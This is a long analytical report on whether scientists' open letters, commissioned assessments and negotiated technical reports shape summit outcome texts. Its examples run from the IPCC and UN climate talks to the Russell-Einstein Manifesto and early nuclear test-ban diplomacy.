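# Do Expert Statements Released Before Diplomatic Summits Change Outcomes?

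## What is a summit statement, and what would show that it mattered?

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto is a warning about nuclear war signed by eleven eminent scholars. One of them, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, presented it to reporters in London on 9 July 1955, according to Pugwash, the scientists' organisation that grew out of the manifesto. Nine days later, the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France opened a summit in Geneva.

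The manifesto is an example of an expert statement, a joint document in which specialists tell governments what they believe or want. Experts often time such documents to a summit, which here means any scheduled meeting, including a treaty conference, at which governments expect to agree on a text. The declaration, treaty or decision that the summit adopts is its outcome text. A recent example is the declaration on AI that governments adopted in November 2026, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Political scientists have long disputed whether expert statements change what governments write in such texts, or what they promise and pay for afterwards.

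### Three kinds of expert statement

An open declaration is a statement, such as a manifesto, petition or open letter, that experts issue on their own initiative and that no government has to answer. In July 1945, seventy scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, petitioned President Truman not to use it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The climate and water scientist Peter Gleick, who collected many examples in *Letters From Scientists to Policymakers* and lists the 1945 petition among the early ones, concedes that nobody can know for sure whether such declarations are useful.

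A commissioned assessment is a review of the evidence that governments ask experts to write. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the International AI Safety Report is a newer example. Governments sometimes help decide the wording. When delegates met in Sweden in 1990 to approve the IPCC's first assessment, the Americans wanted more stress on scientific uncertainty and the Soviets wanted caveats, according to *Politics of approval*, a study of how governments sign off IPCC text. The meeting ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium. Governments still dispute wording. At a biodiversity panel in December 2024, one delegate objected to a passage on cutting greenhouse gas emissions from the health sector, and the sentence stayed in dispute, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), a daily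 record of such talks.

A negotiated technical report is a document that experts appointed by rival governments agree on line by line. The standard example is the 1958 Geneva report on detecting nuclear tests, which Western and Soviet-bloc experts wrote together. The experts work for the governments that will later negotiate a treaty, so both sides have already accepted every sentence. An open declaration doesn't have this backing, even if its signatories are famous.

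The difference also limits what we can learn from the academic literature. In *Leveraging windows of opportunity for expertise to matter in global environmental governance*, Velander and De Donà (2024) define expertise as groups of scientists and other knowledge-holders with a mandate from an international organisation. Findings about such groups may not hold for people who post an open letter online.

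### How governments draft an outcome text

Leaders seldom write summit statements themselves. In the G7, a club of rich democracies, their personal representatives, known as "sherpas", do the drafting. The G8 Centre's *The Documentation of the G7/G8 System*, a University of Toronto guide from the late 1990s, says that sherpas usually start meeting in January, meet up to five times, and finish a "thematic paper" at the last meeting that closely resembles the final draft. The larger G20 works in much the same way. *G20 sherpas reach agreement on a Leaders' Declaration ahead of Johannesburg Summit* (Fabricius, 2025) reports that the G20 sherpas settled the declaration at 8.30 on a Friday morning in November 2025, before the summit opened, after more than five days of talks and a final night without a break.

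Talks at the United Nations move through more formal stages. A chair, a secretariat or a group of countries writes a first version, often called a "zero draft". Delegates then go through it line by line in informal meetings with a facilitator (UN, *The Process of Negotiation*). In May 2026, the ambassadors of Barbados and Malta circulated a revised zero draft on reforming two UN bodies, and member states spent two days reading it line by line (IISD, *Draft resolution on ECOSOC, HLPF reviews revised to align with UN80*, 2026). At UN climate conferences, a draft may start even more loosely, as bullet points from the two negotiators who lead a topic (Carbon Brief, *Interactive* on the 2023 conference).

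Negotiators put square brackets around a word, a paragraph or a whole document when at least one party objects to it, the political scientists Allan and Chasek explain in *Texts*, a guide to studying environmental negotiations. Their example is the temperature goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Going into the last round, the draft had six bracketed versions of the limit on warming, including "below 2 °C", "below 1.5 °C" and "well below 2 °C". Ministers chose and combined options already in that draft, and the adopted article has "well below 2 °C", with a further aim of pursuing 1.5 °C.

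On this calendar, the text is nearly complete by the last week. An open declaration published then may still affect the choice between bracketed phrases, but a demand that no government has put into the draft can succeed only if a government reopens a bargain that all the others regard as closed.

Late changes do happen. Koch (2017) notes in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?* that G7 negotiators have often worked on communiqués until hours before publication, and at Naples in 1994 the sherpas stayed up until 5.30 in the morning. Some of the delay is deliberate. A diplomat told DW's *Behind the scenes* that at least a bit of room for compromise should remain for the leaders. Outsiders have even influenced summit documents at the last moment, although the outsider in this example led a superpower. A few days before the 1990 Houston summit, the Soviet leader Mikhail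 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush, and the G7 leaders discussed the letter and reflected it in their documents. Leaders can also reject a finished text, as Donald Trump did in June 2018 when he withdrew American support from a G7 communiqué he had just agreed to (Bloomberg's *G-20 Is Working on an Endangered Species* (2018)).

### Text, commitments and money

An expert statement could change three things: the outcome text, the commitments that governments make, and the money that they spend.

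Changes to the text are the easiest to see. Uptake means that a statement's wording, number or demand appears in an outcome text, whatever caused it. The opening clauses of a UN decision give reasons, while the "operative" clauses after them set out what governments will do, and delegates fight hardest over those. A phrase that appears only in the opening clauses counts as uptake but may have no other effect. Within a clause, "shall" creates a stronger obligation than "should", and a phrase such as "as appropriate" gives a country a way to avoid the commitment.

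A commitment is a promise, made in or alongside the outcome text, that someone could later check. Looser definitions give higher counts. Researchers at the University of Toronto counted 242 commitments in the G20's 2023 New Delhi declaration, up from 223 a year earlier. *A balloonist’s-eye view of summit declarations* (The Strategist, 2023) includes a sample of them, and one is a vow to "accelerate strong, sustainable, balanced and inclusive growth", which is too vague for anyone to show that a government had broken it.

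Funding is the hardest outcome to win and to trace. Money pledged at a summit is only a commitment until a parliament or ministry pays it, which may take years. By then, many other people have argued for the same budget line.

Press coverage and a place on the agenda are weaker effects, though campaigners often present them as success. Both may help bring about a later decision, but neither shows that any government wrote, promised or paid anything different. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing about environmental non-governmental organisations (NGOs), complain that studies often confuse influence with access, activities or resources. In 1998 the G8's British presidency issued a separate document in response to a petition from Jubilee 2000, a campaign to cancel poor countries' debts. The document shows that leaders had noticed the petition, but a researcher would have to examine what happened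 to the debts to learn whether it changed their policy.

Claims about what a negotiated text says also need checking. In 2019 a coalition of NGOs told its supporters that governments had agreed to a "ban" on plastic waste under the Basel Convention, the treaty on trade in hazardous waste. Allan and Chasek point out that the decision only required exporters of some plastics to get the importing country's consent first.

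### Four tests of influence

Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, proposed that NGOs have influence when they intentionally transmit information that alters negotiators' behaviour. Betsill and Corell later added that the behaviour must differ "from what would have occurred otherwise", and Velander and De Donà adopt this version. The added condition makes a summit statement's influence hard to show, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the statement.

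Historians and political scientists test whether a statement mattered indirectly, through process tracing, which means following drafts, dates and testimony step by step within one case to test a causal claim. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence by how much it can prove. A true explanation must pass a "hoop test", so failing eliminates an explanation, but passing doesn't confirm it. "Smoking gun" evidence confirms an explanation, but its absence only modestly weakens it. "Straw in the wind" evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less likely, and "doubly decisive" evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals. Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly.

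Four questions apply this method to expert statements.

To pass a hoop test, a statement must have come out before the first draft containing its wording. If the wording was in a March draft and the scientists published in May, their publication did not put it there, though they may have lobbied privately beforehand or helped keep it in later drafts. Researchers often lack the date of that first draft, because many drafts circulate only by email or on a password-protected site, and some vanish from the web after the conference. They can usually get the first public version and the final one, but not the versions in between. A leak can fill the gap. In June 1995 a Canadian member of parliament released a draft of that month's G7 communiqué, dated 27 May, so anyone could compare its bracketed passages with the final version.

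If the summit text repeats a statement's distinctive wording or number, that is evidence of influence, and it is stronger the more unusual the wording or number is. Collier's 2019 addendum to the article recommends newer work that puts this in terms of probability. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a historian starts with a 1 in 5 chance that a statement shaped a treaty, which is odds of 1 to 4. The treaty contains an odd figure from the statement. The historian judges that this would happen half the time if the statement had worked and 5% of the time if it had not, so the figure is ten times as likely if the statement had worked. The odds become 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. If the shared words were instead "urgent action", which would appear 90% of the time with influence and 60% without, the odds would rise only to 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. Even an odd figure may come from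 a source that scientists and diplomats both read, or from a country that had pressed for it all along.

One sign that a statement mattered is that participants say they used it. Memoirs, interviews and official records can settle questions that drafts cannot, but Allan and Chasek observe that NGOs tend to overstate their influence, while states understate it to avoid looking as if an unelected lobby had swayed them. An official who volunteers that a scientists' letter changed the delegation's position is therefore a better witness than the person who organised the letter.

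The usual rival explanation for a summit's result is that the powerful governments already wanted it. Neorealist scholars of international relations treat scientific advice as a by-product of state interests with no influence of its own, while others point to cases where experts did redirect policy. Velander and De Donà studied the scientific advisers to the UN desertification convention and took a middle position, that states keep control and experts have to use the rare openings states allow them. State interests and expert advice can also both contribute to a result. A government may want an agreement for commercial reasons and still take the number in it from scientists. The historian should then credit commercial interests with the agreement and the scientists with the number.

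### The missing comparison

Process tracing examines one case at a time, so finding out whether expert statements matter in general requires comparing cases, and the obvious comparison doesn't work.

If experts published a statement before each of ten hypothetical conferences, and three of them reached strong agreements, finding a statement before each success would not show that statements work. The seven failures had statements too, so the presence of a statement cannot explain why the outcomes differed. The statements may still have raised the chance of agreement at every conference, for example from 10% to 30%, or they may have had no effect. The ten cases are equally consistent with both possibilities.

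Comparing ten conferences that had statements with ten that didn't may not show whether the statements mattered. Suppose three of the conferences with statements reached strong agreements, compared with one of those without. Chance alone could produce that difference. If the four agreements had fallen at random among the twenty conferences, three or more would have been in the group with statements about 29% of the time.

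A worse problem, which more data would not fix, is that experts choose when to speak and may well choose moments when governments are ready to act. The invented figures below divide the same twenty conferences by whether the main governments already wanted a deal.

| Main governments beforehand | Strong agreements where experts issued a statement | Strong agreements where they did not |
|---|---|---|
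| Already wanted a deal | 3 of 6 | 1 of 2 |
| Did not want one | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| All conferences | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Willing governments reached agreement half the time and unwilling ones never did, with or without a statement. The whole gap in the bottom row arises because experts issued statements more often where agreement was already likely. If scientists instead write mostly when they have lost hope in the negotiators, the bias runs the other way, and statements will look useless even where they help.

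A useful test would compare summits that had an expert statement with summits that had none, or had one that came too late to matter. The two groups would have to be similar in what the main governments wanted beforehand and in whether an accident or crisis had recently alarmed the public. The researcher would have to define "strong agreement" before looking at the results, and include failed summits that have been forgotten. For most subjects, there have been too few such summits to make this comparison.

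Researchers can more often compare demands within a single summit. Suppose a statement contains five demands (the numbers are again invented). Two were in the draft before the scientists published, two never appear, and one is added afterwards. A campaigner could truthfully report that governments adopted three of the five, but only the one added afterwards might have come from the statement. A historian would then ask which delegation proposed it and where that delegation found it.

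## How could a statement reach the negotiating table?

For a demand that scientists have published to enter an outcome text, some government must propose or accept it, and the others must let it stand. Experts could bring this about in at least five ways, several of which appear in *Introduction* (Haas 1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on how expert networks affect international policy.

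### Five routes

Experts can shape a government's position by persuading its officials, but only if the officials are unsure what their country's interest is and are still writing the delegation's instructions. An open declaration published in the week before a summit comes too late.

Experts can also supply a focal point, which is a number or rule on which negotiators converge because each expects the others to. Suppose one bloc wants to cut a pollutant by 20% and another wants 40%, and each would accept any figure in between rather than go home without a treaty. They still have to pick one. If a scientific panel has published 30%, each bloc can guess that the other will settle there. The figure helps only when both sides want a deal and neither distrusts the panel. If one bloc would rather have no treaty than a 30% cut, the published number won't move it. (Laboratory experiments on thresholds,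 covered later, test how exact the number has to be.)

Scientists may instead reach negotiators through the public. Haas notes that a scientific report can cause a shock when it makes the news, because it catches the attention of voters and officials at the same time. This makes doing nothing politically riskier at home, but only for governments that fear their voters or press. In talks between a democracy and a dictatorship, a public warning may put pressure on the democracy but leave the dictatorship free to wait.

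A statement can help a government that already wants an agreement but has to justify it at home. Leaders can cite the experts to a sceptical parliament and share the blame with them if the policy goes wrong. The statement changes the outcome only if domestic opponents could have blocked the agreement without it. Otherwise, officials are citing it in support of an agreement they would have made anyway.

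Finally, a government can put experts on its delegation, where they attend closed meetings and propose wording. Publishing a statement doesn't achieve this, but a government may appoint some signatories it trusts with confidential instructions.

These routes would leave different evidence. Signs of early persuasion should appear in ministry papers written months before the summit. A government that wants political cover will quote the experts prominently but may have no record of consulting them, so public quotation is weak evidence of persuasion.

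### Epistemic communities

Haas calls the networks that persuade officials "epistemic communities". Their members have recognised expertise and access to policymakers, and they share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Their shared beliefs about causes distinguish them from interest groups. Haas argues that members would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined those beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. A whole profession, such as economists, is too broad to qualify because its members don't share values or a policy project. Keynesian economists who press for particular policies may qualify.

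According to the theory, officials facing a technical problem often don't know what their country should want, and it may take a crisis before they notice this and ask for help. Specialists explain the problem's causes and likely effects, and officials use the explanation to work out their country's interest. In the debate over banning chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, experts helped officials see who would win and lose. Some of the specialists then take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their influence can outlast the crisis. If officials in several countries listen to the same network of specialists, their positions converge and they can agree more easily.

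The studies in Haas's issue cover seven such groups or similar ones, in fields from nuclear arms control to food aid. They compare policymakers' beliefs in one country over time, and countries where a network was active with countries where it wasn't. That is a better design than looking only at successes, and it also revealed limits. In a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, Ikenberry found that experts could agree only in areas removed from the main political fights. Haas concedes that how far states follow a network still depends heavily on the distribution of power among them.

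Later researchers did less to find those limits. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) criticises most of them for studying only groups of scientists and single cases. We cannot learn from single cases how often a well-organised network has no influence.

Open declarations don't fit Haas's account of persuasion well. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* agreed with one text, but their signatures don't show that they agree about how AI would cause harm, or that any ministry consults them. Such a group could still put pressure on a government or give it political cover, even if it doesn't persuade in the way Haas describes.

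### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

Officials who hear from experts may still ignore them. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) examined why, using research on American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that the intended users of expert advice must see it as relevant to a decision they face, credible by scientific standards, and legitimate, meaning that experts produced it through a fair process that took account of different countries' concerns.

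They explain why relevance, credibility and legitimacy all matter by adding people one at a time. When one scientist advises one official, the advice fails if it answers a question the official isn't asking. If a second scientist disagrees, the official has to decide whom to believe, so credibility matters. A second official, perhaps from another country, may ask who chose the scientists and the questions, so legitimacy matters too.

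Advice can be ineffective if it seriously lacks any one of these qualities. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, had little effect on the countries in the biodiversity convention because it addressed questions that did not interest them. In the IPCC's early years, developing countries questioned why so few of their own scientists were involved, an early case of distrust of Northern expertise. Relevance also depends on timing, since advice that arrives too early or too late in a debate may have no decision to inform.

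Involving officials in an assessment makes it more relevant, because scientists working without them may answer the wrong questions, but it may also damage credibility by making the science look biased. Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed 35 senior staff at the World Health Organization, who described similar trade-offs, according to *Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees*, an overview of research on such bodies. The staff also said that the organisation sets up committees partly to promote high-level political messages.

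Cash and colleagues quote a study of global environmental assessments by Clark, Mitchell and others with compatible results. Officials in developing countries may disregard an assessment they find relevant and credible if they think its authors ignored their views. Governments that dislike an assessment's implications will stress whatever scientists are unsure about.

In a 2003 article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, the group wrote that efforts to use science are more likely to succeed when they raise all three qualities at once. Velander and De Donà call the original formulation vague, say that it ignores power, and report that scholars still dispute whether it describes how advice works or prescribes how it should. The theory can also become circular. If a researcher decides that an assessment was irrelevant because governments ignored it, no case could disprove the theory.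 To avoid this, someone would have to rate the advice before knowing what governments did with it.

The three kinds of expert statement probably have different weaknesses. People who can't check the science often judge credibility by who took part, so famous signatories help an open declaration. But its organisers choose the signatories and the wording, and governments that had no say may doubt that the process was fair. A commissioned assessment gives governments a say, but this may make it less independent.

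### What climate negotiators said

The political scientist Katharina Rietig tested some of these ideas in a study of the UN climate talks. *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* (Rietig, 2011) covers the 2009 round that ended in Copenhagen. Rietig interviewed 21 government representatives and 13 academics, surveyed 36 academics, and sat in on 84 meetings and briefings between 2009 and 2011.

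Rietig judged influence with a scale from Betsill and Corell. Influence is low if experts tried and failed to affect the talks. It is medium if they shaped the process, for example by altering the agenda or the position of an important state, and high if their participation can also be linked to the outcome. Rietig also expected experts to have more influence if they acted early, had personal expertise and a strong reputation, promoted their ideas energetically, and were insiders in a delegation.

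The table below gives Rietig's ratings of how much academics influenced governments' positions at each stage. The Umbrella Group is a bloc of industrialised countries outside the EU, including Japan. The G77 and China is the main bloc of developing countries.

| Stage | EU | Umbrella Group | Small island states | Least developed countries | Rest of G77 and China | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
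| Recognising the problem, setting the agenda | High | High | High | High | High | High |
| Consulting and training | High | High | High | High | High | High |
| Forming the national position | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Forming the bloc's position | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Changing national positions in working groups | None | Low | Low | Low | None | Very low |
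| Final meeting of ministers and leaders | None | Low | None | None | None | None |

The decline occurred because governments chose their positions early. An Irish delegate told Rietig that the government most needed experts' input right after the previous annual conference, when it was choosing its position for the next year. EU governments then agreed a common position, which left them very little room to change theirs. Poorer countries stayed open to outside experts for longer because they had fewer specialists of their own. Academics trained their delegates and later joined some of their delegations, including those of Bangladesh and Gambia.

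Each column draws on the accounts of only two or three delegates or delegations, so the differences between blocs are less certain than the overall pattern. A "high" near the top of the table also doesn't mean that academics changed the Copenhagen result, because heads of state set aside the negotiators' long text and a small group of countries wrote the Copenhagen Accord instead. Any phrase an academic had worked into the discarded text was lost unless one of those countries revived it.

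Rietig's larger study of the talks from 2009 to 2011, *‘Neutral’ experts?* (2014), drew on 48 interviews with government representatives from 26 countries, 37 with civil servants and 11 with politicians. It also drew on 46 interviews with experts, 13 of whom represented interest groups as well. Rietig compared what the experts believed about their own influence with what officials said about the experts. The sample leans towards Europe, with nine of the EU's 27 members and three of the 50 least developed countries.

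Officials again said that experts matter most early on. They also tended to rely on experts they already knew and trusted, and they waited for those experts to come forward with data or proposals. This favours researchers who have attended the talks for years. The interviews give little reason to think that being well known to the public provides the same access.

A seat on a delegation gave experts the best access to the text. One expert on a G8 country's delegation, quoted in both studies, described making proposals in a working group, where the chair asked how to phrase them. The same person said delegates sometimes had to defend a government compromise that fell short of what climate change required. This account supports the delegation route, but the expert was describing their own importance. Independent experts were also occasionally involved in drafting. At the 2011 conference in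 Durban, staff of the Meridian Institute, a research organisation that trains negotiators, helped to draft a declaration on forests in the Congo Basin, which the EU and other governments supported.

Civil servants said they treated university researchers as neutral and environmental NGOs as biased, while politicians used whatever information supported their aims, regardless of its source. So the same report could inform a ministry in spring and help its minister defend a position in December. Rietig suspects that civil servants have a reason to stress their advisers' neutrality, because it lets them present a national position as what the science requires.

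The interviews only partly supported Haas's theory. Experts at the talks acted mostly as individuals and coordinated little with others in their discipline. Mixed networks of experts, officials and others with shared aims mattered more. The IPCC's 2007 report strongly influenced governments' positions, but Rietig judges that two years were too few for the main governments to change course before Copenhagen. By 2011 most of them accepted the scientific case for limiting warming to 2 °C.

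Rietig chose the climate talks partly as a hard test, reasoning that ways for experts to influence negotiations that work there should also work where interests clash less. That is plausible, although Rietig warns against generalising from one case. A more important limitation for this report is that Rietig studied experts who attended the talks, not open letters. An open letter aimed at voters might influence negotiations in ways that delegates would not mention when asked about expert advice. But if researchers with personal access could hardly change a position in the final weeks, a letter published then is unlikely to do so by persuading officials.

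### Comparing advisory bodies

The pattern extends beyond climate. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) compares international rules on six subjects: whaling, climate, ozone, biodiversity, North Sea pollution and acid rain. It finds that science matters most in putting a problem on the agenda and less once governments take over the decisions. Even at the start, scientists usually needed help from NGOs, international organisations, a powerful state or an alarming event.

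Governments did not always act when scientists agreed. Scientists agree about the severity of biodiversity loss much as they do about ozone, but ozone is the only one of the four global cases in which governments followed the advice. Governments have also gone further than their advisers. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling, although its scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach.

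Andresen and colleagues explain the differences mainly by how "malign" a problem is, meaning how deep the political conflict over it is. They conclude that the design of the advisory committee matters but is seldom decisive. The IPCC has an elaborate structure and an intensive review process, yet emissions kept rising. They add that climate policy would probably have been even weaker without the IPCC, which is a reasonable guess.

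Andresen and colleagues say that the ozone problem was "benign" partly because scientists reached a consensus and partly because industry had substitutes for the harmful chemicals. If consensus helps to make a problem benign, then "the problem was benign" is not a separate explanation for the success, and we can't use the comparison to work out how much of the credit belongs to the scientists. Six cases are also too few to settle the matter, and the people who chose and classified them knew how each had turned out.

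### When governments help to write the science

Governments help shape the scientific assessments they commission. They comment on drafts of IPCC reports and approve each line of the summary for policymakers, so a government can change the text it will later cite. The theories so far mostly treat governments only as recipients of expert advice.

In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over that year's UN climate conference, claimed that there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels. It could point to the IPCC's latest summary on cutting emissions, which used the term "phase-out" only once, about industrial facilities. Fossil-fuel producers had successfully lobbied against including the phase-out of fossil fuels in that summary. China had proposed softer wording, and Saudi Arabia and India had asked to delete the phrase. *The Global Politics of Scientific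 Consensus* (Hai, 2025), a statistical study of how states bargain inside the IPCC, gives this example.

Hai digitised Earth Negotiations Bulletin records of the sessions that approved six IPCC summaries, three from 2013–14 and three from 2021–23. The records show which countries objected to a draft sentence and which defended it. The data cover 574 statements and 86 countries.

Hai estimated positions from these records using an ideal-point model, a method that political scientists also apply to votes. The model assumes that every country and every draft sentence has a position on a single line. A country is likely to object to sentences far from its position and defend those close to it, and Hai treats silence as a sign of moderate distance. A computer then searches for the positions that best fit the whole record. Hai set the scale by fixing Saudi Arabia at −1 and Germany at 1.

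Old industrial powers such as the United States were at one end of the range of IPCC positions, and emerging economies such as India were at the other. The main dispute was over which large polluters should carry the burden, rather than between large polluters and vulnerable countries. Countries' positions in UN General Assembly votes, which Hai uses to measure support for a US-led world order, explained 48% of the variation in their IPCC positions, while their total emissions explained only 13%.

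Hai also examined whether greater certainty protects science from politics. The IPCC labels its statements by confidence or likelihood, so Hai could compare disputes over firm findings with disputes over uncertain ones. Hai predicted that large polluters could work together to emphasize doubt when a finding was uncertain. They would have little left to argue about when it was firm, except who was to blame and who should pay.

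The data weakly support this. For each statement, Hai scored each pair of countries 100 if they agreed, −100 if they disagreed and 0 if they didn't interact. Countries far apart in UN votes disagreed more, but the gap narrowed somewhat on uncertain statements. Even for the most opposed pairs, moving from the firmest statements to the least certain ones raised the predicted score by only 0.37, and that estimate is noisy. The United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on 14 statements and disagreed on 22, an average of −1.4 over all 574. For them, a rise of 0.37 would mean about two fewer disagreements.

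The results did not support Hai's other prediction, that uncertain science would set large polluters against small ones. Hai suggests that climate science was already too firm by 2013 for this dispute to matter much, but the idea has not been tested with data from the IPCC's early years. The positions of small countries are also hard to judge, since a delegation may stay silent because it lacks staff rather than because it holds moderate views. Still, nothing in the results suggests that greater certainty takes politics out of the science, though it may change what governments argue about.

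Hai notes that the 2021 Glasgow Climate Pact paraphrases several statements from an IPCC summary. But if governments had inserted a phrase into the summary, they might have put it in the pact without any help from scientists, so its appearance there would be almost no evidence of the scientists' influence. A phrase that scientists wrote and governments tried but failed to remove would be much stronger evidence.

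Experts still contribute when states are involved. Andresen and colleagues argue that some political control makes an assessment more acceptable in bitter disputes, especially to poorer countries. Governments may also have more trouble denying a finding they have approved.

Governments don't edit open declarations, though their authors may soften a demand to suit what they think governments will accept. To see what governments changed in a commissioned assessment, a historian has to compare the scientists' draft with the version that governments approved. The IPCC has published governments' comments on the final draft of its latest summary on cutting emissions, so anyone can see who asked for which words.

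## What did scientists' statements achieve in nuclear diplomacy?

No government edited the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, so its text records what eleven scholars wanted to tell the leaders about to meet in Geneva. Nuclear diplomacy also allows a comparison between open declarations and negotiated technical reports, because scientists used both in 1957 and 1958 to seek an end to nuclear tests.

### The manifesto and the Geneva summit

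Bertrand Russell first suggested, in a BBC broadcast in December 1954, that neutral states might set up a commission on the effects of nuclear war, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, a guide to Russell's papers. He soon turned instead to a declaration by a few eminent scientists, which needed no government's consent. Albert Einstein agreed to sign it shortly before dying in April 1955. The other nine signatories were Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling, Cecil Powell, Joseph Rotblat and Hideki Yukawa. Russell tried to balance the list politically, but scientists in the Soviet Union and China refused to sign.

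In the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the signatories asked scientists to "assemble in conference" to assess the danger of the new weapons. They urged governments to admit that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. They thought an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons would be useful, but that only an end to war would remove the danger. Diplomats could hardly have turned any of this into a clause of an agreement in the nine days before the Geneva summit.

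The four leaders met from 18 to 23 July and ended by directing their foreign ministers to keep working on European security and Germany, disarmament, and contacts between East and West. The directive contains no pledge to renounce war or nuclear weapons and no mention of a scientific conference, and it refers disarmament to an existing UN subcommittee. The leaders did write of "removing the threat of war", but diplomats used such phrases so often that this one is almost no evidence of influence.

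Leaders already knew before the manifesto that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, had said in March 1954 that another world war would destroy civilisation. His rivals attacked this as defeatist, which weakened him before his fall in February 1955, as Bone recounts in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*. The Soviet Union also routinely demanded a ban on nuclear weapons, which Western governments resisted because they relied on these weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. Russell privately accepted this argument, writing in December 1955 that a ban would be a military gain for the Soviet Union. By then the foreign ministers had met in Geneva and failed to agree.

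### The slower route through Pugwash

In the History News Network's *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb*, the historian Lawrence Wittner traces the manifesto's influence over decades and argues that it worked mainly by helping to start a campaign. Russell and Rotblat launched the Pugwash conferences, Pauling organised scientists against nuclear testing, and Russell became the first president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Wittner holds that popular pressure then pushed Eisenhower into suspending tests in 1958 and led Kennedy to draw back from testing in the atmosphere. Kennedy also used Norman Cousins, a founder of the American campaign group SANE, as an emissary to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

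The evidence is best for the link between the manifesto and Pugwash. The signatories asked for a conference of scientists from both blocs, and several of them organised one. Because of money and politics, it took two years before 22 participants, including seven Americans, three Soviets and one Chinese scientist, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. The manifesto's most distinctive request was therefore met, though by scientists rather than governments.

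It is harder to show that the Pugwash conferences led to a treaty. McMaster University credits them with a "crucial role" in the 1963 test ban but does not say what they changed. The declaration from a September 1958 Pugwash meeting in Austria, attended by more than 70 delegates, expressed hope that recent technical work on detecting tests would lead to an agreement to end them. Eisenhower had offered to negotiate one a month earlier, so the declaration cannot have prompted his offer. The evidence of influence is stronger for September 1962, when American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground tests. That December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. An unusual idea had entered a government's position within three months, but the 1963 treaty did not need the stations because it doesn't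 cover underground tests.

Wittner also quotes Soviet reformers of the 1980s. The manifesto urges people "to think in a new way", and Mikhail Gorbachev called his foreign policy "new thinking". His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that the manifesto had offered politicians a key to the riddles of the age, and his adviser Georgi Arbatov traced major ideas behind the policy to Einstein and Russell. Spaulding (2025), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, goes further and says that the call for new thinking strongly influenced the reforms that helped end the Cold War.

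These witnesses were close to the decisions and had not organised the manifesto, so their testimony deserves some weight. But it concerns where ideas and vocabulary came from, not whether Gorbachev would have negotiated arms cuts without them, given how much the arms race was costing the Soviet Union. Reformers also had a reason to cite Einstein's authority to sceptical generals, whether or not the manifesto had changed the reformers' own minds.

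### Pauling's petition

By 1957 the public argument had narrowed from abolishing war to stopping nuclear tests. Explosions in the open air scatter radioactive fallout, and in March 1954 fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. On 15 May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling lectured in St Louis on the harm that fallout does. According to *Scientists Campaign Against Nuclear Testing* (Paradowski, 2023), the audience responded so warmly that Pauling and two colleagues wrote an appeal of about 200 words for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. More than 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks, and Pauling sent the appeal to Eisenhower. In January 1958 Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the UN Secretary-General a list of more than 9,000 names.

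This demand was far more precise than the manifesto's, but governments already knew it. Adlai Stevenson had campaigned for a test ban as the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, and American and Soviet diplomats both raised the idea at disarmament talks in London in 1957. The petition may have made a test ban politically harder for a president to refuse, but it did not put one on the agenda.

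A Gallup poll in 1960 found that more than 60% of Americans favoured a test ban, up from 20% three years earlier. Pauling's contribution to that change is unclear, because other scientists were publicising the dangers too, including a group in St Louis that found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Governments may also have influenced opinion, since by 1960 the nuclear powers had stopped testing and were negotiating, which probably made a ban seem more realistic.

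The petition, which had nine thousand signatures, also did not resolve the main official objection. American negotiators had insisted since 1946 that an arms agreement was worthless without a way to detect cheating, and the petition did not propose one.

### The Conference of Experts

In a letter to Khrushchev of 28 April 1958, Eisenhower proposed that government-appointed scientists from both sides work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Khrushchev, who had dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic, accepted a month later. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes a divided Washington, where Eisenhower and his secretary of state tended to support a test ban while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed one. The American delegation reflected this split, with one opponent of a ban, one moderate supporter and a neutral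 chairman, the physicist James Fisk.

Experts from eight countries, four from each bloc, met in Geneva in July and August. In 30 sessions they reviewed the signals an explosion produces: sound waves in air and water, seismic waves in the ground, radioactive debris and radio pulses. Underground tests were the hardest to detect because rock can trap the debris, leaving mainly seismic waves, which look much like those from a small earthquake.

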